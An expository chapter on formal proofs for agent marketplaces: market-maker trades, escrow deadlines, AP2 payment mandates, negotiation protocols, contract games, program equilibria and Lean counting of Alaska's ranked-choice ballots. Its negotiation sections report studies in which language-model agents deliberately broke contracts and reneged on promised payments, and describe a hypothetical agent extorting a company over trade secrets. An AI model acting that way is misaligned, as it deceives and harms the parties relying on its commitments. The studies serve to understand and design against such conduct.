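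Pusceddu and Bartoletti proved in Lean that a trade is optimal if it makes the ratio of the reserves match outside prices, and derived a formula for its size. After the sale of 3 B, the pool has 12 A and 9 B, and each reserve is worth 36 euros. Traders seeking a profit therefore keep the pool's price close to the market price. Their profit comes from the depositors, whose reserves were worth 78 euros before the trade and 72 after.

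The model leaves out the fees that pools usually charge, and Pusceddu and Bartoletti expected that adding them would mean reworking all the results about trades. *A Formal Approach to AMM Fee Mechanisms with Lean 4* (2026) addresses this. Pusceddu and Bartoletti's proofs also concern an abstract design. They note that Nielsen, Annenkov and Spitters had earlier used Coq to verify a specific market maker, Dexter2, and to generate code that can run on its blockchain. That proof shows that the program's recorded balances agree with its past transactions, but it doesn't cover what traders gain. Anyone who wanted both kinds of assurance about the same pool would have to connect the two models.

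### An escrow that always ends

Once the marketplace has matched a buyer with a seller, the goods and money have to change hands. Suppose a buyer's agent agrees to pay 80 euros for a used camera, and the escrow has these rules:

1. The buyer deposits 80 euros.
2. If the seller doesn't ship the camera within 3 days, the buyer gets the money back.
3. If the seller ships the camera, the escrow pays the seller when the buyer confirms that it has arrived.

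It is easy to prove that the escrow never pays the seller without the buyer's confirmation and never pays out more than 80 euros. But if the camera arrives and the buyer never confirms, perhaps because the buyer's principal has switched off the agent, the 80 euros stay in escrow forever, even though nobody has broken a rule. The refund rule doesn't apply because the seller shipped on time, and the payment rule doesn't apply because the buyer hasn't confirmed.

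Both proofs concern safety properties, which forbid bad events. As with Ada and Ben's first specification, a program that keeps the money for ever satisfies them. The missing requirement is a liveness property, which demands that something good eventually happens. Here it could be that whenever the escrow holds money, the rules let somebody release it by a fixed date, without needing the cooperation of whoever has stopped responding. These rules have that property:

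| State | Possible events | If nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
| Paid | The seller ships | After day 3, the buyer gets 80 euros |
| Shipped | The buyer confirms and the seller gets 80 euros, or the buyer objects | After day 14, the seller gets 80 euros |
| Disputed | An arbiter awards the money to the buyer or the seller | After day 30, each gets 40 euros |

The proof is that every event either pays out the money or moves the deal one row down the table, never back up. Each row has a deadline with a payment attached, so the escrow can always pay out by the end of day 30.

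The defaults still need thought, because each one favours somebody. If the contract pays the seller after 14 days of silence, the buyer's agent has to check for the parcel in time. If the arbiter never replies and the contract splits the money after day 30, a seller who shipped an empty box gets 40 euros. A full refund would instead reward buyers who object to everything. The arbiter also needs evidence about what arrived.

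An escrow that is a smart contract can trap the money in another way. A program on a blockchain runs only when somebody sends it a message, even if a deadline has passed, so "the buyer gets 80 euros after day 3" means that somebody can trigger the refund after day 3. If only the buyer's agent can do that, switching off the agent traps the money again. Letting anyone trigger the payment is safer, since the contract already fixes who receives it.

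### Two large losses

Smart contracts have lost a lot of money because nobody had proved fairly simple properties of them. In June 2016 an attacker took tens of millions of dollars' worth of cryptocurrency from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. The property the fund needed was that no member could withdraw more than their balance. To guarantee this, its record of what it owed had to match the money it held whenever another program could act, but the two did not always match. Ada and Ben's two-step swap has the same kind of flaw.

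Balancer, an automated market maker, lost far more on 3 November 2025. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) puts the loss at over 100 million dollars across nine blockchain networks. Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) quotes a same-day estimate of about 128 million. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) gives over 125 million, including losses at projects that had copied Balancer's code, and reports that about 45 million has been recovered.

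The cause was rounding. Pusceddu and Bartoletti's model uses real numbers, but programs on a blockchain generally work in whole units and have to round. Suppose the pool with 18 A and 6 B could pay out only whole tokens. A trader who sells it 1 B should receive 18/7, or about 2.57 A. If the pool rounds down and pays 2, the product of its reserves rises from 108 to 16 × 7 = 112. If it rounds up and pays 3, the product falls to 15 × 7 = 105, and the depositors have lost a little. The property to prove is that no trade ever lowers the product:

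(r₀ + x)(r₁ − y) ≥ r₀r₁

Balancer's formula was more complicated. According to BlockSec, the program rounded inconsistently when it scaled amounts up and down, which distorted the quantity that was supposed to stay constant, and therefore the price of shares in the pool. No valid proof could have shown that the deployed program preserved this quantity. Trail of Bits concludes that developers need to document and test such properties thoroughly, and that the usual rule of rounding in the pool's favour is no longer enough in every case. A Lean proof has to cover the arithmetic that the program actually performs, because one that used real numbers would not have caught this error.

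Expert review did not prevent the loss. OpenZeppelin (2025) had audited earlier versions of the code, before the flaw was introduced, and an audit or proof applies only to the version examined.

### What a signed mandate proves

So far we have assumed that the buyer's agent is entitled to spend the money. A seller can't tell this from the agent's messages, since the agent might have misunderstood its instructions or be following somebody else's. Payment companies are addressing this with mandates, signed records of what a principal has allowed an agent to do.

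The best-documented system is AP2, a protocol that Google started. It has two types of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers the payment. Each can be open, meaning that it sets limits on a future purchase, or closed, meaning that it approves one specific purchase. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, reports that the version announced in April lets agents buy things while their principals are away, such as concert tickets the moment they go on sale. Under the rules in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, such a purchase could go like this:

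1. Kim's agent drafts open mandates for two seats at a particular concert, at a total of no more than 120 euros, valid until midnight. Kim approves them on a screen that ordinary software controls, not a language model. The mandates include the agent's public key, so that other agents can't use them.
2. When sales open, the merchant offers two seats for 110 euros and signs the offer.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for this purchase. They contain a hash of the merchant's offer, so nobody can change the seats or the price afterwards without invalidating them.
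4. The company that holds Kim's card details checks the payment mandate against Kim's limits and releases a credential for the payment. The merchant checks the checkout mandate against the limits and against its own offer.
5. The payment processor checks that the credential fits this purchase and takes the money. The agent receives signed receipts.

Deterministic code must do all the checking, because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. If Kim later disputes the charge, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what each party approved.

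The signatures prove that someone with access to Kim's key approved these limits, that the merchant made this offer, and that neither text has changed. The checks show that the offer falls within the limits, but not that Kim read them or that the agent found a good deal. If the same seats cost 70 euros elsewhere, the purchase at 110 is still valid. If Kim asked the agent for seats near the stage but the mandates specify only the price, seats far from the stage also pass every check.

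A mandate also does not prove that the seller will deliver what it sold. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) treats a successful AP2 check as logically independent of later decisions about which resource to activate. This matters when an agent buys access to software, because the agent may receive broader access than its principal paid for. For its experiments, the paper adds a record, not part of AP2, that ties the payment to what the provider supplied.

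An agent could also exceed a spending limit by making several purchases. If Kim's agent showed the same open mandates to two merchants and bought tickets for 110 euros from each, both purchases would be within the limit of 120, but Kim would have spent 220. AP2 forbids agents to present open mandates again unless the previous attempt was rejected. A faulty or dishonest agent could ignore that rule, so somebody else has to enforce it. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, lists this among the duties of the verifiers, who must allow repeated use only when the mandate permits it and the combined total stays within the limit. The company that holds Kim's card details is best placed to do this, since each merchant sees only its own sale.

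AP2 doesn't specify how to resolve disputes or how one shopping agent can pass its authority to another. It also isn't a provable contract, because it doesn't require a proof that the checking code is correct. Its checks before payment do a similar job to a contract's gate, but a gate that required a proof for each purchase could enforce more complicated conditions than a price limit.

AP2 has several rivals and partners. FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that sets standards for authentication, announced in April that it would develop specifications drawing on AP2 and on Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a compatible record of what the consumer authorised. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* describes a proposal from EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, for a service that would let payment companies look up the consumer's instructions before, during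 and after a transaction. Visa, Mastercard and Ant International are also working on common ways to identify agents, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). A merchant that can identify an agent still needs to know what that agent may buy.

PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. Merchants would then have to accept mandates in several formats, and a limit of 120 euros might include the booking fee in one format and exclude it in another. The companies could use a solver to find such differences, as the buyer and seller of computing did with their two translations.

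### Trials with real and simulated buyers

Real purchases by agents are still rare. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a live transaction in which an agent bought a cup of coffee under Verifiable Intent. In a Singapore pilot, an agent bought digital services within limits a business had set, using a Mastercard product that enforces spending limits at the point of payment. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that Mastercard's chief executive said the numbers are not yet significant overall but are growing every week. PYMNTS found that 56 per cent of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37 per cent would let it authorise a payment.

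Simulations let researchers study busier markets without risking anyone's money. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source environment in which language-model agents act for both consumers and businesses. The agents search for a partner, ask questions, possibly negotiate, and complete a transaction. Because the consumers and businesses are synthetic, researchers can measure how much the participants gain and compare this with the gains under ideal behaviour and in markets without agents. They can also test whether the agents are biased or easy to manipulate.

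Such a measurement can reveal problems that the checks on matching, escrow and mandates would miss. In the market for computing, the best possible gain is 8 euros. If the agents traded in the sequence that produced three deals, the participants would gain only 6 euros, or 75 per cent of that, even if every trade followed the exchange's rules, every escrow paid out on time and every mandate was valid. A simulation can detect the shortfall because it includes each participant's true values, but a real marketplace has only bids and asks, which may misstate those values.

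## Encoding a negotiation

Marketplace orders have a fixed form, but two agents bargaining over one sale can write almost anything to each other, including bluffs, flattery and remarks like "780 might be possible". The contract therefore has to separate binding offers and acceptances from ordinary talk. As in Ada and Ben's bicycle sale, it fixes the moves but leaves strategy and persuasion to the agents. Each principal can also set limits for its own agent.

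*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) defines a negotiation protocol as a function that, after each message, returns an agreed contract, a breakdown, or a signal to continue. In the paper's experiments, a customer and a supplier could write what they liked for up to 50 rounds, but they reached an agreement only when the customer accepted the supplier's most recent formal contract.

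### Alternating offers

Suppose two agents are negotiating over a second-hand piano. The buyer will pay at most 900 euros, and the seller wants at least 700. Their protocol could read:

```
The buyer's agent moves first, and the agents then take turns.
Each move is one of these:
  offer p    proposes a sale at p euros and rejects the other agent's last offer
  accept     makes the sale binding at the price in the other agent's last offer
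  leave      ends the talks with no sale
An agent that makes no move for an hour counts as having left.
The tenth offer is the last. The other agent can only accept it or leave.
The agents may also send each other text, which never counts as a move.
```

An agent can't withdraw an offer while the other agent is considering it. This avoids disputes when one agent accepts an offer just as the other tries to withdraw it, but an agent should offer 780 euros only if it is ready to trade at that price for the next hour.

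Each principal then adds a gate. The buyer's gate blocks any offer or acceptance above 900 euros, and the seller's blocks any below 700. It is then easy to prove that every sale price is between 700 and 900 euros, inclusive, because one agent must offer the price and the other must accept it, so it passes both gates. The talks also end within eleven hours, since there are at most ten offers and a final reply. Both proofs hold however honest or skilled the agents are. If the seller's agent lied about the piano's history and the buyer's agent believed it, the buyer's gate would still block a price of 901 euros.

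The limits should not appear in the shared text of the contract, because both agents can read it. Each principal needs a private gate.

### What price to expect

In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein worked out how two rational agents would bargain if they took turns making offers with no final round, knew each other's limits, and lost something by waiting. Suppose their discount factor is 0.9, so a gain one round later is worth 90 per cent as much as the same gain now. Selling the piano creates a gain of 900 − 700 = 200 euros to divide.

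Let x be the share that an agent can secure when it is its turn to make an offer. The other agent could refuse, make its own offer in the next round and secure x then, which is worth 0.9x now. It will therefore accept 0.9x now, and the agent making the offer keeps the rest:

x = 200 − 0.9x, so x = 200 / 1.9 ≈ 105.26

If the buyer's agent goes first, it offers 900 − 105.26 = 794.74 euros, or about 795, and the seller's agent accepts immediately. A more patient side gets a better price. If the buyer needed the piano by Saturday and had a discount factor of only 0.8, the price would rise to about 829 euros.

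The protocol above differs from Rubinstein's model because it has a last offer. Whoever makes that offer can demand practically the whole gain, and both agents take this into account from the start. Working backwards from the last offer gives these prices:

| Rules | Price in euros |
|---|---|
| Buyer first, no last offer | 794.74 |
| Seller first, no last offer | 805.26 |
| Buyer first, ten offers | 831.44 |
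| Buyer first, eleven offers | 761.70 |

A drafter who caps the talks at ten offers to keep them short might not notice that the cap favours the seller by 37 euros. A random ending is fairer. If the contract ends the talks with probability 0.1 after every refusal, neither agent knows which offer will be the last. The risk of a breakdown also gives agents that care about their average gain a discount factor of 0.9, so the price returns to 795. The chance of reaching a fifty-first offer is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. However, real agents rarely agree on the first offer, so a random ending would prevent some sales that they would eventually have made.

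Real agents also don't usually know each other's limits, and by the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem no protocol can then guarantee every worthwhile sale without a subsidy. Secrecy matters most when only one side loses it. Suppose the buyer's agent carelessly reveals its limit of 900, while the seller's agent keeps its own floor secret. The seller's agent can then ask for 899 and claim it can't go lower. If the buyer's agent believes this, it will accept, because 899 is still better than no piano. The price passes both gates and every proof about the contract remains true, but the buyer gains 1 euro instead of 105. As with Kim's concert tickets, the spending limit doesn't ensure a good price below it.

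The buyer could reduce the damage with a limit that rises during the talks. It might start at 720 euros and go up by 18 after each offer, reaching 900 after the tenth. A seller's agent that knew only the final limit would find a price of 899 blocked for most of the talks. If it learned the whole schedule, it could wait for the limit to reach 900.

Differences in skill between agents can matter as much as a leak. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model trained to bargain and rewarded for its economic gain. It captured more than twice as much surplus as general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4. Even if both principals have verified the same protocol, the one with the weaker agent will probably get a worse deal.

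### Asking several suppliers

Alternating offers suit two parties. One buyer and many suppliers can use the older Contract Net protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980. An agent called the manager announces a task and a deadline, and other agents send bids. The manager awards the task to one bidder, which then has to do the work and report the result.

The specification must define how long a bid is binding. Suppose a translation agent can do one job on Tuesday and bids for two. If its bids are binding, it may win both jobs and fail to do one of them. If they aren't, a manager may choose the agent after it has taken other work, and by then the other bidders may be busy too. One solution is to require the winner to confirm within ten minutes while the second-best bid stays open. Another is to limit an agent's open bids to the number of days it has free, but a gate can check this only if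 it has access to the agent's bids to every manager.

The manager can choose on any grounds, including quality or past experience, so an agent has no guarantee that bidding honestly is its best strategy. If only price matters, the manager can use the second-price rule from auctions, awarding the job to the lowest bidder and paying the second-lowest bid.

### Payments that change the game

In some negotiations the agents know what they should both do, but each would gain by letting the other do it alone. Suppose two firms' agents maintain a shared list of fraudulent sellers. Each can check its entries carefully or save effort by skipping the checks. Their payoffs, with agent A's first, are:

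| | B checks | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A checks | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A skips | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B checks, A gets 5 by skipping and 3 by checking. If B skips, A gets 1 by skipping and 0 by checking. B faces the same choice, so both skip and get 1, although both would get 3 if they both checked.

Now suppose they sign a contract under which an agent that skips alone pays 3 to the other:

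| | B checks | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A checks | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| A skips | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Checking is now better for each agent whatever the other does. Any payment above 2 would have the same effect. The contract still allows skipping, but in equilibrium neither agent pays.

Both agents need to sign the whole contract. Suppose instead that each separately promised to pay 3 if it skipped alone. A could replace its promise with a smaller one of 1.10. B would still check, because checking would earn it 1.10 if A skipped, compared with 1 for skipping too. A could then skip, pay 1.10 and keep 3.90, which is more than the 3 it would get by checking. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a general proof by Jackson and Wilkie that unilateral promises of payment can't achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

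*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies contracts of this kind among learning agents. Each contract is a function that assigns every agent a payment, positive or negative, for each combination of circumstances and actions, and the payments always add up to zero. One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. The agents can still take any action afterwards, but the contract automatically changes their rewards.

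They proved that if the agents can observe everything and have a wide enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. In such an equilibrium, each agent's plan is best for it at every stage of the game, so nobody relies on threats they would not carry out. The proof works because the proposer can keep the entire gain. In the example, A could add a clause requiring B to pay 2 on signing. B would then get 3 − 2 = 1, the same as without a contract, and A would get 5. Since A keeps everything above B's 1, A wants the total to be as large as possible.

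This is efficient but not very fair. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the transfers, though this may reduce the total. Letting several agents propose contracts doesn't reliably help, since the result may then not be the best possible, as they showed. An agent might behave badly before another agent makes its proposal, to be paid more for agreeing to stop.

They trained groups of 2, 4 and 8 agents by reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error. In one of the five games, agents eat apples that grow only while a nearby river is clean, but cleaning the river earns nothing. Under a contract, the other agents could together pay up to 0.2 points for each piece of waste an agent removed. In another game, an ambulance could pay the cars ahead to let it through. The researchers compared contracts with selfish training, with voluntary gifts, and with a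 single controller trained to maximise the group's total reward.

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best possible total at all three group sizes, while selfish agents and agents that could give gifts settled on poor outcomes. Contracts with a standard learning algorithm did worse in the apple game with 4 or 8 agents. When agents first trained on randomly chosen contracts, to learn what each was worth before choosing one, contracts at least matched the central controller in all the more complex games except a harvesting game with two agents, who had so much room that they hardly needed a contract.

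These results support the theory, but the researchers decided by hand which behaviour to reward or penalise in each game, and the agents chose only the size of the payment. Enforcement was also perfect, since the software changed the rewards directly.

### Language models that sign contracts

Language-model agents can draft the terms themselves. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. They told each agent to maximise its own points. Under the contract mechanism, every agent proposed a contract, the agents voted on the proposals, and each could still reject the winner. The table shows average results on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates:

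| Mechanism | Average result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Changing partners, with a record of past behaviour | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator that can act for the agents | 0.70 |
| A contract with payments | 0.80 |

Some models gained more than others under contracts. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. Contracts were also harder to draft in some games. In a game about sharing the returns from an investment, most models' proposals made cooperation a stable outcome only 50 to 67 per cent of the time.

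Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, compared contracts in code with contracts in ordinary language. Two copies of the same model crossed a board of red and blue squares, paying for each move with a chip of the square's colour. One player had red chips and the other blue, so on some boards neither could reach the goal without help. Without a contract, players could promise to pay for each other's moves and then refuse, and they refused 32 per cent of promised payments on average across the six models.

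In the code version, a language model turned the agreement into a list of squares and payments, both players approved the list, and software enforced it. In the ordinary-language version, a language model reread the whole negotiation before each move to decide whether the agreement covered it. On boards where the players needed each other, both players reached the goal in 79 per cent of games with code, 46 per cent with ordinary language and 61 per cent with no contract.

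Players did worse with an ordinary-language contract than with none. In both the language and code versions, they typically covered only about 2.6 of the 4 squares they needed. With code, they noticed the gap more often and proposed 3.0 further deals per game, compared with 1.4 in the language version. Players who turned down a deal in the language version nearly always cited the existing contract as a reason. The code's precise list probably made the missing squares easier to see. The models were fairly old and mostly played each board once, so the exact percentages may not carry over to current agents.

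A contract can also commit agents to a mediocre plan. In *Use Your Words*, Schiavone had two Gemini 2.0 models negotiate unenforced contracts, and they agreed every time. In a three-player game where the group could earn 40 points by taking money in pairs, the agents with contracts agreed to take it one at a time and earned 25 to 30.

In the most recent study, Sajja and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol on eleven-week catering contracts. Ingredients could spoil, prices could change and deliveries could go missing. Of 162 negotiations, 159 reached agreement, but 15 per cent of the contracts left at least one side worse off on average than it would have been with no deal. In one of the most uncertain settings, only three of the nine model pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides. A simple program did better by starting with an ambitious target and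 lowering it as the deadline approached. None of the models added clauses for shortfalls unless a prompt suggested it.

The researchers then tested whether agents would keep contracts, in 4,860 games using 180 prepared contracts. The agents were told to maximise their own gain, and nothing forced them to keep the contracts. GPT-5.6 Sol, as the customer, broke the contract in 90 per cent of games against a supplier that kept its word as long as the customer did, usually by withholding the last payment after receiving all the food. The three models broke it in 16 to 42 per cent of games when they were suppliers facing a similarly reliable customer. Making the contracts easier to keep didn't help. In a preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning, 94 per cent of the customers' breaches were deliberate.

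Telling agents not to break contracts first, or telling them they would deal with the same partner again, cut these rates sharply, to between 3 and 13 per cent. But a principal who wants more profit can leave either message out of the prompt. An escrow that took the last payment in advance would stop the customers' usual breach regardless of the prompt. It couldn't make a supplier cook the food, but it could withhold the money if the food didn't arrive.

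### Programs that read each other's code

The agents maintaining the list of fraudulent sellers could also cooperate without payment if each could make its choice depend on the other's. Suppose each submits a program that can read the other's source code before deciding whether to check. The simplest cooperative program chooses to check when the other program is identical to it, and skips otherwise. If both agents submit this program, both get 3. If one switches to a different program, it gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

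Moshe Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium in 2004. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) note that others had found the same program in the 1980s, and that it is fragile because two programs that do the same thing will refuse to cooperate if one has an extra comment or is written in a different programming language. Keeping a list of acceptable programs helps a little, but somebody has to decide in advance what goes on it.

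If two programs each run the other to see what it does, they loop forever. One way to avoid this is for a program to cooperate outright with a small probability, say 1 per cent, and otherwise run the other program and copy its choice. If both programs do this, one of the nested runs eventually cooperates outright, and all the earlier ones copy it. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) considers how programs that avoid the loop in different ways fare against each other.

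Barasz and colleagues use proof instead of simulation. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet, since each is waiting for a proof about the other. Let P mean that the first cooperates and Q that the second does, and write □P for "there is a proof of P". The argument has four steps:

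1. By the way the programs work, □Q → P and □P → Q.
2. A proof of "P and Q" would contain a proof of each, so □(P and Q) → (P and Q).
3. Löb's theorem says that if a suitable proof system can prove □S → S for some statement S, then it can prove S itself.
4. Taking S to be "P and Q", the system proves that both programs cooperate. Each search therefore finds a proof, and both do cooperate.

This works even if the two programs are in different languages or use somewhat different proof systems. Real programs can't search forever, but Barasz and colleagues explain that a FairBot limited to proofs of a certain length still cooperates with a copy of itself if that limit is high enough. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) develops the theory for such limited agents.

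FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 points when it could have had 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues see this as a fault and propose PrudentBot, which, before it cooperates, also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators. People drafting a contract might reasonably prefer FairBot, since an unconditional cooperator may be acting for a trusting principal.

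Nobody can currently prove how a large language model will act from its billions of parameters, so two such models can't use FairBot's method on each other directly. Each could instead submit a short program for the contract to run. A mediator is simpler still. In the tests by Tewolde and colleagues, an agent could hand its decision to a mediator with public rules, such as cooperating if everyone had delegated and defecting otherwise. Agents who delegate make the same conditional promise as in a program equilibrium, without needing Löb's theorem, but they have to trust whoever runs the mediator.

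### Bargaining without revealing secrets

Suppose an agent has found a flaw in a company's software and wants to sell the details. The company can't judge what they are worth without reading them, but after reading them it has no need to pay. Kenneth Arrow described this problem of selling information in 1962.

Secure hardware, which can run a program while hiding its data from the machine's owner, offers a possible solution. The seller puts the details inside, and the company sends in an agent with a fixed budget to read them and bargain there. If the two sides agree, the hardware releases the details and the payment together. If they don't, it erases everything, including the agent's memory. The main property to prove is that no information about the flaw gets out without payment.

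That property is easy to break by accident. Suppose the company can see the offers its agent made, and each offer is a whole number of euros from 1 to 1,024. The agent could learn that the flaw is in file 517, offer 517 euros, and let the sale fail. The company would then know where to look without paying anything. The specification should therefore keep rejected offers inside and release only the words "no sale".

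The same arrangement could protect the limits in the piano sale. If both agents entered their limits and the program set the price halfway between them, the price would be 800 euros, and the seller's agent could not have discovered the buyer's limit of 900, which allowed it to demand 899. But the buyer's agent could bring the price down to 750 by reporting a limit of 800. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, warn that agents may misreport their information even to a mediator whose commitments are sound. The price can also reveal the other side's limit. A buyer who honestly reported 900 and then paid 800 could calculate that the seller's floor was 700, which would be useful if they bargained again.

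An ordinary blockchain is poorly suited to confidential negotiations. As Sun and colleagues describe, whoever decides the order of transactions can read them first and insert their own just before or after. Someone who saw the buyer's agent about to accept 750 euros for the piano could buy it first and offer it to the buyer for 850.

### Credible threats

Whatever makes a promise believable can also make a threat believable. Suppose the buyer's agent could prove, before the talks began, that it could not pay more than 701 euros for the piano. The seller would do best to accept 701 and gain 1 euro. Without the proof, the seller could ignore the demand, because a buyer who values the piano at 900 would probably still pay 750. The seller's agent could likewise commit to refusing anything below 899. If each agent committed before learning of the other's commitment, there would be no sale and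 the two sides would lose the whole gain of 200 euros.

Players can make similar demands through programs that read each other's code. In the game about the list of fraudulent sellers, A could submit a program that checks its entries half the time if B's program always checks, and never checks otherwise. If B's program always checks, B gets (3 + 0)/2 = 1.50 and A gets (3 + 5)/2 = 4. Otherwise, B gets at most 1. This is also a program equilibrium, so the ability to commit doesn't by itself lead to fair cooperation.

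Sun and colleagues expect agents to compete to commit first, perhaps by flooding the network so that nobody else's commitment arrives in time. Some evidence suggests that hard bargaining helps the side with the advantage. Wyse and colleagues studied a board game in which some players could reach the goal alone while their partners needed help. When they bargained over points, stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers gained a net 7.4 on average.

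One reply is that a contract can enforce only the commitments that all the affected parties have signed, as in the contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues, where any one party can block a contract. The seller would not sign the buyer's promise to refuse 702 euros. But consent protects a party less if somebody can first make the alternative to signing worse. An agent that threatened to publish a company's trade secrets could get the company to sign a contract paying the agent 50,000 euros for silence. The company would consent because the contract left it better off than publication would. A rule against such contracts would have to compare the company's position under the contract with its position before the threat, and it is difficult to specify in general which point in time counts as before the threat.

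The potential victim can also commit. If a company could prove that it would never pay for silence, an agent that wanted money would have no reason to threaten it. This helps only if the company commits first and the other agent knows about it. If the agent had already made an irrevocable threat, it would carry the threat out, and both sides would suffer.

For ordinary bargaining, the most practical protection is probably to limit what agents can prove to each other. The buyer's demand for a price of 701 works only if the seller can verify that the buyer's agent can't pay more. If the contract lets an agent prove that its moves follow the protocol, but not what its private limit is, the seller can treat "I can't go above 701" as a bluff. An agent could still get around this by publishing its code or locking up its money outside the contract.

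## Encoding an election

Encoding an election takes more than adding up votes, because real ballots contain mistakes and the rules have to settle what each mistake means. Alaska's rules are a detailed example. In the state's general elections, voters rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority of first choices, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes and transfer each of that candidate's ballots to the next candidate on it who is still in the race. They repeat this until two candidates remain, and the one with more votes wins. This method is called instant-runoff voting. Alaskans adopted it in 2020 and have since voted twice to keep it, most recently on 3 November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Alaska voters reject ballot measure seeking to repeal open primaries* (2026).

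In *Counting by the Book*, Horowitz (2026) wrote Alaska's counting rules in Lean and used them to recount 115 contests from 2022 and 2024. The recount confirmed every winner but found ballots that the state appears to have counted differently from the most natural reading of its own law.

### From statute to program

The Lean version has three layers:

- The vocabulary defines ballots, candidates and rounds, along with terms from the statute such as "overvote" and "skipped ranking".
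- The specification states which outcomes the statute permits: whom officials may eliminate in a round, who may win, and which ballots stay in the count.
- The implementation is a function that computes those outcomes from a list of ballots.

The statute defines an overvote as giving the same ranking to more than one candidate. If M(b, k) is the set of candidates marked at rank k on ballot b, this becomes:

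overvote(b, k) ⇔ there are c and c′ in M(b, k) with c ≠ c′

Horowitz stores a ballot as a list of ranks, each with its own list of candidates. The statute describes a ranking as the number a voter assigns to a candidate, which suggests a function from candidates to numbers. But a function can't give one candidate two numbers, and Alaskan voters can mark the same candidate at several ranks.

In the specification, officials may eliminate a candidate if at least three remain and none of the others has fewer votes. The statute describes what happens to a candidate's votes "if the candidate with the fewest votes is defeated", but doesn't state that this candidate must be defeated. Horowitz infers this from another clause, which breaks ties for last place by lot and makes sense only if the last-placed candidate is eliminated. That clause mentions only two-way ties, and she extends it to larger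 ones.

Ties can give an election more than one permitted result. In one of her examples, three voters rank only A, two rank B and then C, and two rank C and then A. B and C tie for last place. If the lot eliminates B, C wins by 4 to 3. If it eliminates C, A wins by 5 to 2. The function returns both results as two branches of a tree.

The main theorem is that, for every election, the specification permits a candidate to win after a given series of eliminations exactly when the function's tree contains a branch with that series and that winner. The function therefore produces every permitted result and no others.

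The statute is in English, so no theorem can prove that the specification matches it, and only a reader can judge whether it does. To make this easier, Horowitz kept the vocabulary and specification as close to the legal text as Lean allows, clause by clause, and published them beside it. Language models, mainly Claude Opus 5.5, helped write the proofs, but she wrote or reviewed the main definitions and theorem statements herself.

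The theorem covers elections in general, and applying it to a real one means putting all the ballots into a proof. The August 2022 special election had 192,289 ballots but only 691 different patterns of marks. Horowitz proved that counting the ballots by pattern gives the same result as counting them one by one. This made it practical for Lean to check the full outcome of all 115 contests.

### One ballot, two readings

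In November 2022, Nick Begich, Chris Bye, Sarah Palin and Mary Peltola ran for Alaska's seat in the US House of Representatives. One voter marked Begich first, second and third, and Palin fourth. Two rules apply to this ballot. A regulation requires officials to count a repeated candidate at the highest ranking and "disregard the remaining rankings for that candidate". Under the statute, a ballot that skips two rankings in a row becomes inactive and permanently drops out of the count.

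The result depends on what "disregard" means. It could mean that the extra marks for Begich can't earn him another vote but are still marks, so the second and third rankings aren't blank. Or it could mean that officials treat the ballot as if the extra marks weren't there, which leaves two blanks in a row.

| Round | Already eliminated | If the extra marks remain | If they become blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
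| 1 | Nobody | Begich | Begich |
| 2 | Bye | Begich | Begich |
| 3 | Bye and Begich | Palin | Inactive |

Horowitz uses the first reading in what she calls the statutory model. The published results match the second.

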